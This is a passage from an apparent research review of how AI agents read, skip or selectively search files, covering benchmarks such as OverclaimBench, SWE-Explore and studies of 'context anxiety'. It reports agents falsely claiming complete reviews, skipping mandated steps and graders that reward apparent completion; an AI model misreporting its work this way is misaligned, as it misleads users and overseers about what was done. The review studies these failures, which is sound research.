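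Experiments are therefore needed to establish how much readers can detect. Shin's raters recognised none of the 15 compliant sessions, although random guessing among the three labels would have got about five right. They probably shared a tendency to assume that models had cheated. In a preliminary test on the same material, six language models chose the right label 40% to 53% of the time on average, and the best reached 60%, compared with about 33% for guessing. The text apparently contained some clues, but too few to rely on. Scoring from the tool-call log was right at least 95% of the time on a simpler two-way version of the question.

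OverclaimBench supports a narrower version of Shin's claim. In about a fifth of the incomplete runs, the agent admitted that it had not read everything, so the user could learn of the gap from the text. A claim of full coverage is much less informative. Claude Fable 5 wrote in one infrastructure review that it had read all of the roughly 100 files, when it had touched 78, and in another it correctly wrote that it had covered all of them.

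### The same files under different prompts

*Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) offers evidence that agents' reading depends heavily on what the user asks for. Kozachek and Srivastava built four small workplaces out of files, including one for a city's participatory budget and one for a hospital's ward planning. Each had a file describing the workspace, along with records, procedures and schedules. Ten models worked in them under four prompts, for a total of 2,400 runs of up to 50 turns each.

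Three of the prompts set no task. One was "Do what you want." Under these prompts, agents read the records in 96.9% of runs but produced a document or set themselves a task in only 18.7%. The fourth prompt asked for a short text file summarising the files in the directory. Agents then produced something in 86.0% of runs but read the records in only 50.0%, so in at least 36.0% of runs they produced something without reading the records.

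These folders held only about a dozen files, so neither the context window nor the effort of reading can explain the difference. The agents had the same tools and files under every prompt. One likely reason is that a task gives an agent a stopping point. DeepSeek-V3 finished the summary in three turns, whereas an agent with no task could keep reading until it ran out of turns. Much of that extra reading was useless. Across all the runs, agents used 27.3% of their turns to reread files.

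However, the summary task is weak evidence about serious reviews. It asked for something short, and an agent could reasonably have taken it as a request for an overview based on file names and the workspace description. Most of the ten models were also small or old, including GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 8B. When a fifth prompt asked agents to look at the files and see what needed doing, they read a record in 90% of runs. An instruction that draws attention to the files may therefore prevent much of the skipping, though agents acted on what they read in few of these runs.

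### How much relevant code agents find

A review requires an agent to cover a whole folder, but most coding work doesn't. To fix a bug, an agent needs to find the few relevant parts of a large repository. *SWE-Explore* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this search separately from the repair, on 848 reported problems in 203 open-source projects. The projects averaged 759 files and about 180,000 lines of code, not counting tests.

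Each agent had to return the five regions of code most relevant to the problem. To decide which lines were relevant, the researchers took those that at least two successful repair runs had read, then refined the selection, first with a model and then by hand. Five general coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, all running GPT-5.4, found about two-thirds of the relevant files, but the regions they returned contained only 14% to 19% of the relevant lines.

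The experiment scored only the regions the agents submitted, not what they saw. An agent could read a whole file and then name one function in it, so the score does not show that the agents saw less than a fifth of the code that mattered.

The list of relevant lines is also broad. It averaged 1,578 lines per problem, and a line could qualify because two successful agents had happened to open the same long file. To test the submitted regions, Zhang and colleagues gave a separate repair agent only those regions. It fixed 48.0% of the problems with Claude Code's selection and 50.3% with Codex's, compared with 59.7% when it had all of the relevant lines and 4.7% with random code. Less than a fifth of the relevant lines was enough to reach at least 80% of the success rate achieved with all of them, so most of the missing lines can't have been essential.

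In tests by Zhang and colleagues, loading too little code was a greater risk for a repair agent than loading too much. When they removed parts of the relevant code at random, the success rate on easier problems stayed low until the agent had between half and three-quarters of it. Adding irrelevant code mattered much less once most of the relevant code was there.

*CONTEXTBENCH* (2026) comes closer to measuring what agents loaded, because it records the code they inspect while repairing a problem. Experienced developers marked the lines needed for each repair, and the researchers checked many of these selections by having a model attempt the repair from those lines alone. Five agents running GPT-5 found 46% to 61% of the marked lines. Four different models running in the same simple harness found 31% to 61%. Of these, Gemini 2.5 Pro found the fewest lines, 31%, and fixed the fewest problems,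 36.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 59% of the lines and fixed 53.0% of the problems.

These agents missed a large share of the relevant code, but well under the 81% to 86% that SWE-Explore could be misread as reporting. They also inspected some relevant code that they did not carry into their final repairs. On *CONTEXTBENCH*'s measure of this, GPT-5 scored 0.18 and Devstral 2 scored 0.44. A failed repair can thus involve both code that the agent never read and code that it read but did not use.

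### Why agents might skip reading

The explanation researchers discuss most is that training rewards the appearance of finished work. After learning to predict text, models go through further training in which a grader scores their answers or actions. Claiming to have read 240 proofs takes far fewer steps than reading them, and if the grader sees only the final report, a convincing false claim may score as well as a complete review. Admitting a gap may even score worse than the false claim.

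Smyth and colleagues describe two ways a model could come to claim work it has not done. It might have learned to exploit graders that could not tell whether it had finished a task or only claimed to. Or its training tasks might have been so easy that it always did the work it reported, and so never learned that its reports could differ from its work. In that case it would have behaved well throughout training and begun to make false claims only when the work became tedious. The OverclaimBench results fit both explanations, and Smyth and colleagues did not test either.

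Some outside evidence supports the first explanation. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. But the later GPT-5.6 models claimed a complete review in 48.4% of their incomplete OverclaimBench runs, and 93.6% of all the incomplete runs were misleading in one way or the other. Either the training did not carry over to long reviews, which are possible but laborious, or the grader was only part of the cause.

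Shin goes further and offers a proof that training on text alone makes a gap between promises and actions inevitable. The proof starts from the fact that a reward based only on text is the same for two models that write the same text but act differently. Such a reward does nothing to prevent skipping, but this doesn't show that training will produce a model that skips, unless something else makes skipping more attractive, such as taking less work. Shin's best supporting evidence is that compliance varied with the kind of instruction. Models recorded a reason for each decision 97% of the time when told to, but masked personal data before analysing it only 4% of the time. Shin argues that graders reward visible explanations and not the order of invisible steps. That is plausible, but Shin inferred what the graders reward rather than measuring it.

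Rewards for apparent completion also explain the false reports better than they explain the unread files. When Smyth and colleagues required subagents, agents read far more, but their reports on the runs that remained incomplete were no more honest. This suggests that skipping and misreporting have partly different causes, so a remedy for one may not fix the other.

The availability of low-effort batch tools is the explanation with the most direct experimental support, since compliance rose when Shin removed them. But removing every alternative to individual reading would increase individual reading whatever the agent's reason for avoiding it. The experiment therefore shows that the tools made skipping possible, but not why the models preferred them. Reliability was apparently not the reason, because in another of Shin's experiments models used a batch tool about as often when it gave false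 results as when it gave accurate ones. Batch tools also can't fully explain the skipping, because models skipped the step in the task of masking personal data, where no such tool was available.

A third possibility is that agents learn to stop early because their training tasks are short. If most training tasks end after 20 tool calls, an agent may come to treat 20 calls as a normal amount of work and stop there when a job needs 200. Smyth and colleagues cite controlled studies in other settings in which training on short tasks led agents to stop early even though they could have continued, and in which agents left available tool calls unused. This mechanism would also explain why subagents helped, since each had fewer files to read and so a task closer to the usual length. But the subagent experiment did not vary how the models were trained, and the agents may also have taken the instruction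 to delegate as a sign that the user expected thorough work. A direct test would be to train some copies of a model on short tasks and others on long ones, then compare how many of the 519 backlog documents each copy opened.

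## The view that models stop early because they misjudge their remaining room

An agent may also leave files unread because it wrongly concludes that they won't fit in its context window. Good evidence shows that models sometimes stop or try to save space when they have plenty left, but the evidence that they do this because they misjudge how much remains is much weaker.

### Cognition's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5

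The term "context anxiety" comes from Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025), a blog post about adapting the company's coding agent, Devin, to Anthropic's new model. As its context filled, Sonnet 4.5 summarised its progress and rushed to finish tasks, sometimes taking shortcuts or leaving work incomplete when it still had plenty of room. Its estimates of its remaining tokens were precise but consistently too low. Instructions at the start of the prompt did not fix this, so Cognition repeated them at the end.

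Cognition had more success when it switched on the model's 1-million-token window but still capped use at 200,000 tokens. The agent then stopped taking shortcuts. It could use no more text than before, so neither running out of room nor a decline in recall with length explains the earlier shortcuts. This is the most direct evidence from a working agent that models misjudge their remaining room, but Cognition published no counts of runs or failures, so the size of the effect is unknown.

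Sonnet 4.5 also made many tool calls at once while its context was fairly empty and became more cautious as it approached the limit. In a long reading job, such an agent might read later files less thoroughly than earlier ones.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

A few months earlier, researchers at Apple had started a related argument with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025). They tested reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. In that puzzle, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, so 8 disks need 255 moves, 10 need 1,023 and 12 need 4,095. The models had to list every move.

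Accuracy fell to almost zero at a certain stack size, about eight or nine disks for most models. Near that point the models also began to write less working, although most were far below their 64,000-token limit. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had reached a limit in their ability to reason.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) replied that the models understood the solution but declined to write it all out. When someone else reran the puzzle, a model had stopped with the words "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". At about 10 tokens per move, a 9-disk solution takes about 5,100 tokens, and even a 12-disk solution would fit within the limit. Lawsen therefore suggested that the models misjudged how much they could write. Several models also did very well when Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the 15-disk solution.

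This reply is weak evidence. Lawsen ran too few trials for firm conclusions and credited Claude Opus with most of the writing. According to The Decoder, he later called the paper a joke filled with errors. The program test also measures a different skill. Standard programs for this puzzle are probably in the models' training data, so a model could reproduce one without being able to work through the moves.

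In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues pointed to where the first wrong move occurred. With 8 disks, it came at around move 40 of 255, and with 10 disks it usually came within the first 100 or so. A model that stopped only to save space would have made correct moves until it stopped. However, the researchers analysed only answers in the requested format. This may have excluded runs in which a model declined to list the moves, so their figures show that wrong moves were common but not that refusals were rare.

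Two later experiments removed the need for a long answer. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a fixed number of moves at a time, starting each request from the current position. The model still began to fail at around 8 disks. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 make each move with a tool call, which returned the new position. Both models failed on smaller puzzles than when they wrote out the whole solution, and often returned to earlier positions.

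Su and colleagues ran each condition only once, but their setup didn't require the models to write a long answer or remember where the disks were, so neither a shortage of room nor a recall failure is a good explanation for the errors. Some Tower of Hanoi failures are wrong moves and others are refusals, and an accuracy score doesn't show how many are of each kind.

### Counting the refusals

Igbinedion and colleagues counted them for six reasoning models. They describe puzzles with 2 to 12 disks and 30 problems per size, which would make 330 problems, but they report 270 because they skipped 9 and 11 disks to save resources, as they explain in an appendix. They also say the easiest problem takes 7 moves, but that is the 3-disk puzzle, and the 2-disk puzzle takes only 3. API errors reduced the 1,620 runs to 1,585.

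The researchers separated refusals from wrong answers by having a judge model check each run's working for statements that the full answer would be too long or impractical to write out.

| Model | Share of failures in which the model gave up, citing too little room | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% | 68% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% | 64% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% | 66% |
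| o4 Mini | 19.7% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% | 61% |

The models that gave up most were not the least accurate. Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never cited a lack of room, yet it solved the fewest problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model for which Cognition reported context anxiety, was among the models that did so least often. The puzzle may therefore involve a different behaviour from the one in Devin, where the model worked through long sessions as its context filled.

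The judge was also unreliable. The method section describes a panel of judges, but the main results use one. When Igbinedion and colleagues repeated the detection with six judges, pairs of judges agreed 77.9% of the time. They also had three people label 50 runs. The panel's agreement with the human consensus was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the people agreed with each other only slightly better, at 0.48. Against the human labels, the panel flagged 21.2% of the runs it should have passed and missed 20.0% of those it should have flagged. The gap between 73.4% and 5.1% is too large to be noise, but the difference between 10.7% and 5.1% is too small to mean much.

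Some of the refusals were correct because the answer would not have fitted within the output limit. The researchers estimate that each move takes about 25 tokens in a Claude model's answer, so a 12-disk solution needs about 102,000 tokens, but the limit was 64,000. Judging by the reported accuracies, 12-disk problems make up about a third of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures, and the model refused nearly all of the hardest problems. Almost half of the failures counted as its context anxiety could therefore have been correct refusals. DeepSeek R1's 12-disk answer would have fitted, but with less than 7,000 tokens left for its working.

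These calculations are approximate because the accuracy figures also have problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reportedly solved 2% of the 12-disk problems, but a score of 2% is impossible on 30 problems, and according to the token estimate, no correct answer could have fit.

The refusals on smaller puzzles are better examples of apparent exhaustion. An 8-disk solution takes a Claude model about 6,400 tokens, a tenth of the limit. A second task, finding the shortest path through a grid, is an even clearer example because the longest answer was 24 short lines. Igbinedion and colleagues estimate that the largest grids take about 7,000 tokens, assuming the model redraws the grid at each step, which is still far below every model's limit. They found that runs in which the model complained about length were less accurate on this task too, but they do not report how common the complaints were.

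Each prompt contained only a short set of rules and one puzzle, so none of these failures involves unread content or recalling a long document.

### Whether overestimates cause the stopping

Igbinedion and colleagues argue that models give up because they overestimate how many tokens a task needs. They measured this with the ratio

T = estimated tokens / actual tokens,

where 1 is a perfect estimate. To limit the influence of outliers, they replaced the most extreme 1% of values at each end with less extreme ones. In runs with complaints about length, the models overestimated by about 24%. In the other runs, they underestimated by 19%.

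The measurement does not test the claim, because the researchers showed each model its completed answer and then asked it to count the tokens. An error in that count can't show what led the model to stop, because the model made it after stopping. The error could even be a result of stopping early. If models tend to overestimate the length of short texts and underestimate that of long ones, they would overestimate abandoned answers simply because those answers are short.

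The error is also too small to explain most refusals. A 10-disk solution takes a Claude model about 25,600 tokens, and a 24% overestimate would raise that to 31,700, still half the limit. An overestimate of 24% makes a job that fits look too big only if the job needs more than about 81% of the available room. All of the OverclaimBench tasks were below that share for the commercial models, so this error alone would not have made any of them seem too long.

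Suppose an agent with a 1-million-token window stops after 60 of the 100 files in the running example. It has used 300,000 tokens and has 700,000 left, while the remaining files need 200,000. To conclude that they would not fit, it would have to overestimate their length by a factor of 3.5 or be badly wrong about the size of its window. Igbinedion and colleagues did not measure the models' estimates of their own limits, and the puzzle prompt does not state a limit. The puzzles also require long outputs, whereas a reading job mostly adds input. An agent doing a reading job must estimate the length of files it has not yet opened, and the puzzle results do not show how well models do that.

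A simpler explanation for some refusals is that models have learned not to send people thousands of lines of repetitive text. "To avoid making this too long" reads more like a choice about style than a claim that the tokens will run out. The judge's instructions covered both kinds of statement, because they included answers that a model called impractical to list. A better test would ask the model for its estimate before it starts, or change the stated budget and keep the puzzle the same.

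The evidence that context anxiety harms performance has similar problems. After adjusting for the model and the number of disks, Igbinedion and colleagues found that accuracy was 15.3 percentage points lower in runs with complaints about length. Part of this gap follows by definition, since a model that doesn't write out the answer can't get it right. Correct answers with such complaints were 54% longer on the Tower of Hanoi but shorter on the grid task, so the effect on efficiency was not consistent.

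### Training the complaints away

If remarks about length cause failures, training a model not to make them should raise its accuracy. Igbinedion and colleagues tried this with GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI. They collected correct solutions from several models, discarded any whose reasoning mentioned a lack of room, and trained the model on the reasoning in the rest. The training puzzles had even numbers of disks and the test puzzles had odd numbers. For comparison, they trained a second copy on all of the correct solutions, including the discarded ones.

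| Test | Original model | Trained without complaints | Trained on all correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanoi, 3 disks | 96.7% | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| Hanoi, 5 disks | 76.7% | 83.3% | 46.7% |
| Hanoi, 7 disks | 3.3% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Grid, 5×5 | 3.3% | 30.0% | 23.3% |
| Grid, 7×7 | 0.0% | 6.7% | 0.0% |

Training can evidently change the behaviour, since the complaints fell from 0.28 to 0.12 with 5 disks and from 0.63 to 0.34 with 7. The 7-disk figures are strong evidence of misjudgement, because that solution takes only about 1,650 tokens.

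Accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi barely improved, however. With 30 problems per size, the model solved two more at 5 disks and one more at 7. At 7 disks, the complaints almost halved, but the model still failed 28 of the 30 problems. Most of these failures must have had another cause, and the complaint may often have been a sign that the model could not solve the puzzle. Accuracy improved more on the small grids, but the comparison model showed most of the same improvement, so removing the complaints was not the main reason for it.

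### How well models estimate the length of their context

In *Context Language Models*, Shao, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested estimation more directly. They gave three models 50 inputs of different lengths and asked how many tokens were in the context. On the longer inputs, the guesses clustered around a few recurring values, such as 6,200, 9,800 and 10,400. This suggests the models were repeating familiar figures rather than measuring the text. GPT-5.4 was the most accurate of the three.

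Claude 4.6 Sonnet tended to underestimate the length of its context. A model that makes this mistake would think it had more room than it did, so it should run on too long. Cognition reported the opposite for Sonnet 4.5. Poor estimates are therefore common, but they wouldn't always make a model stop early.

Stating the correct token count partway through the input made the estimates much better, and a count closer to the end helped more. A harness can easily add such counts, for example to every tool result. If bad estimates were the main reason models economise, showing them the count should mostly stop it.

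### Compacting early with the count in view

A study from NVIDIA, *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (Devoto, Vem and colleagues, 2026), suggests that showing models how much context they have used is not enough. The study let models decide when to compact their context. In the main task, they answered 90 questions about US federal finances by searching and reading a large collection of documents. The harness displayed a live indicator of how much of their context budget they had used, along with an instruction to consider compacting only at 85%. With this instruction, most models waited until they were close to that point.

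Without the instruction, three of the four models compacted much earlier.

| Model | Context budget | Median share of the budget in use at the first compaction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 128,000 tokens | 16% |
| Kimi K3 | 128,000 tokens | 29% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 256,000 tokens | 40% |

The fourth, GPT-6.1 Sol, was less sensitive to the change. Opus first compacted its context when it held only about 20,000 tokens and had room for more than 100,000 more. Devoto and colleagues call this context anxiety, but the models had been shown how much room was left, so a wrong count is an unlikely cause. They suggest that training may have taught some models to economise, since Kimi K3's developers penalised overly long runs. Compacting early could also make sense for a model that works less well with a long context.

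With budgets of 128,000 tokens or more, Kimi and DeepSeek scored about 8 points lower without the instruction than in a harness that compacted for them, while GPT and Opus showed no comparable change. Eight points is only about seven questions, and the two setups also differ in whether the model or the harness does the compacting, so the early timing may not account for the whole loss.

In early compaction, the model itself replaces text with a summary long before the window is full. This is easy to confuse with a recall failure, although the original text is no longer in the context. The model could still fetch it from an archive in this harness, but Kimi did so after only 7% of its compactions and DeepSeek after 3%.

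Opus also stopped early in a way closer to Cognition's account. With a 64,000-token budget, the harness warned each model when its context was nearly full. The other models mostly compacted their context and carried on, while Opus usually wrapped up and answered. Opus really was running out of room in these runs, but it could have made more by compacting.

### Shorter reasoning without any complaint about room

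A model can also cut its work short without mentioning its limits. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave reasoning models 400 International Mathematical Olympiad-level problems, either alone or after a long passage of Shakespeare. The models wrote out far less reasoning when the irrelevant text came first.

| Model | Accuracy, problem alone | Accuracy, after Shakespeare | Tokens of working, problem alone | Tokens of working, after Shakespeare |
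|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 29,615 | 23,380 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | 23,090 | 19,879 |

On a set of graduate-level science questions, the score of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, fell further, from 78.3% to 57.6%, and the model wrote about a third as much reasoning. On easier mathematics problems, adding a few hundred irrelevant tokens shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18%, though so few tokens could hardly have left it short of room in its context window.

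Rodionov and colleagues examined the reasoning of an older model, Qwen3-32B, to find out what the models left out. It took almost as long as before to reach its first candidate answer, but the reasoning after that, where a model usually checks its result, was 36.1% shorter. The model briefly noted that the Shakespeare was irrelevant before continuing.

The researchers then took the same nearly finished reasoning, cut off the last 64 tokens and had the model continue it in different contexts. The model ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens 21% of the time when the problem stood alone and 46% of the time after 16,000 irrelevant tokens. Since the earlier reasoning was identical, the surrounding text must have caused the difference. This tests causation much more strongly than an estimate collected after the run.

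Irrelevant text also made the model more confident. When it rated its confidence in working it had written after the Shakespeare, it gave the highest score 41.2% of the time with the problem alone and 85.4% of the time with 16,000 irrelevant tokens in front. The model stopped because it was too sure that it had finished, which differs from context anxiety, described by Igbinedion and colleagues as a model's doubt that it can finish.

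Making the models work longer recovered only part of the loss. Telling gpt-oss-120b to reason as thoroughly as possible lengthened its working by about 14% but did not improve its accuracy after the Shakespeare, which was 61.8%. When the researchers added an instruction at the end of Gemma 4 31B's working to check everything again, its accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% with the Shakespeare still in the context and to 71.8% with it removed. In a separate experiment, they trained a small model to reason at nearly full length despite irrelevant text, but it still lost accuracy. The extra text therefore seems to make the checks less effective as well as less frequent.

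The problem came directly after the irrelevant text, and the researchers found no sign that the models had misunderstood it or lost track of it, so this is not a recall failure in the usual sense. The models had not run out of room either. Rodionov and colleagues did not test agents, but an agent that has loaded 60 files has far more surrounding text than these models did. If the effect carries over, it could read every file, recall every number and still submit a wrong total because it skipped a final check.

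## The view that reading selectively is a sound method

An agent may do its job well without reading most of its files. If the task is to find one fact in a thousand documents, loading all of them wastes money and may make the answer worse. Belcak and colleagues doubt that models need long contexts at all. Their results and several others show that searching often works as well as loading everything. Searching works much less well when the answer depends on every item, or when the agent can't guess which words to search for.

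### The case for reading less

Long contexts are expensive. Belcak and colleagues found that three open models cost 3.6 to 7 times as much per generated token with a 256,000-token window as with a 16,000-token one. Text that an agent has already read also adds to the cost of every later call.

Most of a long document is usually irrelevant to the question. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Read Less, Solve More*, looked at questions about long documents for which people had marked the supporting passages. For the median question, these passages made up 3.17% of the document. An agent has to load more than that to find and check the passages, but it rarely needs the whole document.

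According to *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026), searches took up about 43% of agents' turns and 28% of their spending. Agents needed 3 to 6 search turns per run when files had plain names and were in one folder, but 7 to 16 when they had random identifiers and were in nested folders.

### Seven benchmarks with the text stored as files

To test selective reading, Belcak and colleagues saved each long input as one or more files and gave the agent a command line, which it could use to search for words or read passages of up to 8,000 characters. They instructed it to read only what it needed. In most tests, the harness compacted the context at 12,000 tokens and never let it exceed 16,000. The baseline was the same model given the input in the benchmark's usual way.

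| Benchmark | Opus 4.5, baseline | Opus 4.5, searching | GPT-5.6 Sol, baseline | GPT-5.6 Sol, searching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench v2 (mixed long documents) | 68.0 | 67.6 | 70.8 | 72.6 |
| LOONG (sets of reports, legal cases or papers) | 70.1 | 79.3 | 79.3 | 82.7 |
| AA-LCR (reasoning across documents) | 65.0 | 84.0 | 82.0 | 83.0 |
| Needle in a haystack | 60.0 | 100.0 | 80.0 | 100.0 |
| RULER | 62.5 | 95.7 | 65.5 | 96.4 |
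| Counting-Stars (32 marked numbers) | 98.5 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 99.7 |
| BABILong (facts hidden in books) | 67.1 | 92.0 | 70.7 | 94.0 |

The searching agent scored lower in only one of the 14 comparisons, by 0.4 points, or two of LongBench v2's 503 questions. Even there, the Opus baseline may not have had the documents pasted into its prompt. It used only about 35,000 new tokens per question, plus a great deal of re-sent text, which looks like an agent reading in many steps rather than a model receiving documents of up to 2 million words.

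The LOONG result is the most persuasive because the benchmark's questions usually depend on several complete documents. Lowering the limit from 48,000 to 16,000 tokens reduced Opus's score only from 79.8 to 79.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 84.6 to 82.7. The typical run needed at most one compaction, so most of the saving came from searching rather than summarising.

The large gains probably overstate the benefit of selective reading. First, the RULER inputs were 256,000 and 500,000 tokens long, but Opus 4.5 has a 200,000-token window, and Belcak and colleagues do not explain how its baseline handled them. GPT-5.6 Sol's window is large enough, so its results are a fairer test. Second, the agents generated far more text per question. On LOONG, the baselines averaged fewer than 250 tokens per answer, while with the 16,000-token limit the Opus agent averaged about 4,200 and the GPT agent about 8,600.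 Some of the improvement may come from this extra reasoning, which a model could also do with the full text in its prompt.

### One action per context

Belcak and colleagues also tested how much of its history an agent needs. In the most extreme version, the harness started a new context after every action. The model received the task and a summary of its progress, ran one command, updated the summary and lost everything else.

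On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, Opus 4.5 scored 70.0% with its full history and 70.2% this way. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 84.4% to 82.4%. On 89 command-line tasks, Opus rose from 47.2% to 51.8%, while GPT fell from 87.6% to 84.3%, a loss of three tasks. The contexts typically peaked at 7,000 to 9,000 tokens.

These tasks suit the method because the agent's edits stay on the disk, where the agent can inspect them in its next context. A running total over 100 files is not recorded unless the agent writes it down. Scores on FRAMES, a benchmark of questions that combine facts from 2 to 15 Wikipedia articles, fell slightly but consistently. In a milder version of the experiment, with ordinary compaction, both models lost 1.3 to 3.7 points at every limit.

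Frequent compaction also requires a capable model. At the 16,000-token limit, all five open models that the researchers tested did worse on SWE-bench Verified than with their full history. Qwen 3 Coder Next fell from 53.0% to 3.6%, mostly because its wordy steps left little room for progress between compactions.

### Coding agents as readers

Cao, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents are Effective Long-Context Processors*, gave ordinary coding agents similar tasks without telling them how to read. The researchers mainly used Codex running GPT-5, on 200 questions from each of five benchmarks.

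| Benchmark | Average size in tokens | Best published score | Best coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus (research questions over 100,000 web pages) | 750 million | 80.0 | 88.5 |
| Oolong-Synthetic (labelling and counting) | 536,000 | 64.4 | 71.8 |
| Oolong-Real (the same with real transcripts) | 385,000 | 24.1 | 37.5 |
| LongBench v2 | 188,000 | 63.3 | 62.5 |
| Natural Questions (facts from Wikipedia) | 3 trillion | 50.9 | 56.0 |

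The paper's headline figure is an average relative gain of 17.3% over the best published results. Much of this comes from Oolong-Real, where the score rose by 56% to only 37.5. The average gain on the other four benchmarks is about 8%. The comparison also somewhat favours the agents, because it uses the best of several agent set-ups for each benchmark and some of the published scores come from the full set of questions instead of the sample.

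The agents adapted their method to the task. On BrowseComp-Plus, they used each result to write the next search. One question described a professional gamer through the spouse of a game company's founder. The agent searched for the founder, then the spouse, then the company's game and its players, and then opened a file to check the player's year of birth.

On the Oolong tasks, the agents mostly wrote scripts. One task was to find which user had written the largest number of contradictory sentence pairs, among 1,772 unlabeled pairs. The agent wrote a program that counted a pair as a contradiction if the second sentence contained a word such as "no", "not" or "never", then looked at the results and added more patterns. The program processed every pair, but the model loaded few of them. The model's answer therefore depended on a crude rule, which could miss contradictions that had no negative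 word and count pairs that didn't contradict each other.

On LongBench v2, Codex scored 61.5 and GPT-5 given the text directly scored 61.0. Cao and colleagues attribute this result to the model's own ability to reason over long texts, but that explanation is hard to reconcile with their finding that the agent read very little on this benchmark.

Better search tools did not always help. Adding a standard keyword-ranking tool lowered Codex's score on BrowseComp-Plus from 88.5 to 78.5. Agents with such a tool ran fewer searches of their own, so they may have missed documents that the tool ranked poorly.

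### When partial reading costs accuracy

The amount of text an agent has to search makes a large difference. In *Is Progressive Disclosure All You Need for Long-Context Agents?*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked agents questions about novels stored as files. In progressive disclosure, the agent first sees a short description, then an index, and opens a chapter only if the index suggests it is relevant. The researchers compared this with giving the agent the plain text, and with a two-level version that kept a description of every chapter in the context from the start. The table gives Codex's scores out of 100 on open questions in English, using GPT-5.4-mini.

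| Novels in the folder | Plain text | One-level index | Two-level index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.8 |
| 5 | 65.7 | 70.8 | 66.7 |
| 10 | 57.7 | 58.2 | 60.6 |
| 20 | 25.7 | 46.2 | 26.7 |

With one novel, Codex found the right passages by searching for names in the question, so the index added almost nothing. With 20 novels, it often failed to find the right book, and the one-level index recovered much of the loss. The index recovered little of the loss on questions in Chinese, where Codex's score fell from 69.8 with five novels to 4.3 with 20 and rose only to 9.5 with the index.

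He and colleagues also found that agents sometimes answered multiple-choice questions about famous novels after only a few tool calls, probably from memory of their training data, so a correct answer in such a test does not show that the search succeeded.

In *MEMENTO*, the study of questions about whole books, Zhang and colleagues found a clearer case of searching doing worse than loading everything. GLM-5.3 scored 75.8% with the full book and 43.4% as a searching agent on NovelHopQA, whose questions connect facts from different parts of a novel. On NovelQA, another set of questions, it did equally well both ways. The harness also reset the agent's context, so missing notes rather than poor searches may explain part of the NovelHopQA loss. GPT-5.5's very low score in the same harness is even weaker evidence against searching, because only 21.4% of its runs gave an answer in the required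 format. Corrected for this, its score was 57.1%, about the same as with the full book.

Liu and colleagues built SparseRead, a reading tool that takes an agent's description of the information it needs and returns only matching passages. Across six models and five types of task, agents with the tool used 15.7% to 92.9% fewer tokens than ordinary agents and scored at least as well in 29 of the 30 combinations of model and task type. But token use rose by 49% to 309% when the researchers forced agents to read in excerpts on three small tasks, such as writing a discount calculator, for which the ordinary tools were already enough.

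An agent can't always know in advance whether excerpts will be enough, so SparseRead limits the cost of a wrong guess. If the full document has length L, the tool adds up the excerpts it has delivered, E, and switches to the full document before E would exceed L. The most text it can deliver is therefore

E + L ≤ 2L,

or twice the length of the document. For a 5,000-token file, the worst case is about 10,000 tokens, and a successful search may need only a few hundred.

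### Tasks that need some items and tasks that need all

Whether selective reading is sound depends mainly on how many items the answer requires. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, classify tasks by how this number grows with the input. Finding one fact requires one passage, however long the text is. Counting the entries in a category requires every entry. Finding all pairs of entries that fit a condition requires checking every possible pair, which is n(n − 1)/2 pairs for n entries, or 4,950 for 100.

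Their recursive language model is a harness designed for the harder tasks. It stores the prompt as a variable in a programming environment and at first shows the model only basic facts about it, such as its length and first few words. The model then writes code to inspect the text, split it into pieces and call a language model on each piece. The results go into other variables, and only a short preview of any output enters the main model's context. Because the calls can run inside a loop, a few lines of code can send every piece of a very long text to a model.

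The researchers compared this with GPT-5 given the text directly and with OpenCode, a coding agent that used GPT-5 to search the text in a file.

| Task | Items needed | GPT-5 alone | OpenCode, text in a file | Recursive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus, 1,000 documents | A few documents | 0.0 (text too long) | 94.0 | 91.3 |
| OOLONG | Nearly every entry | 44.0 | 52.0 | 56.0 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | Nearly every pair of entries | 0.1 | 4.8 | 58.0 |

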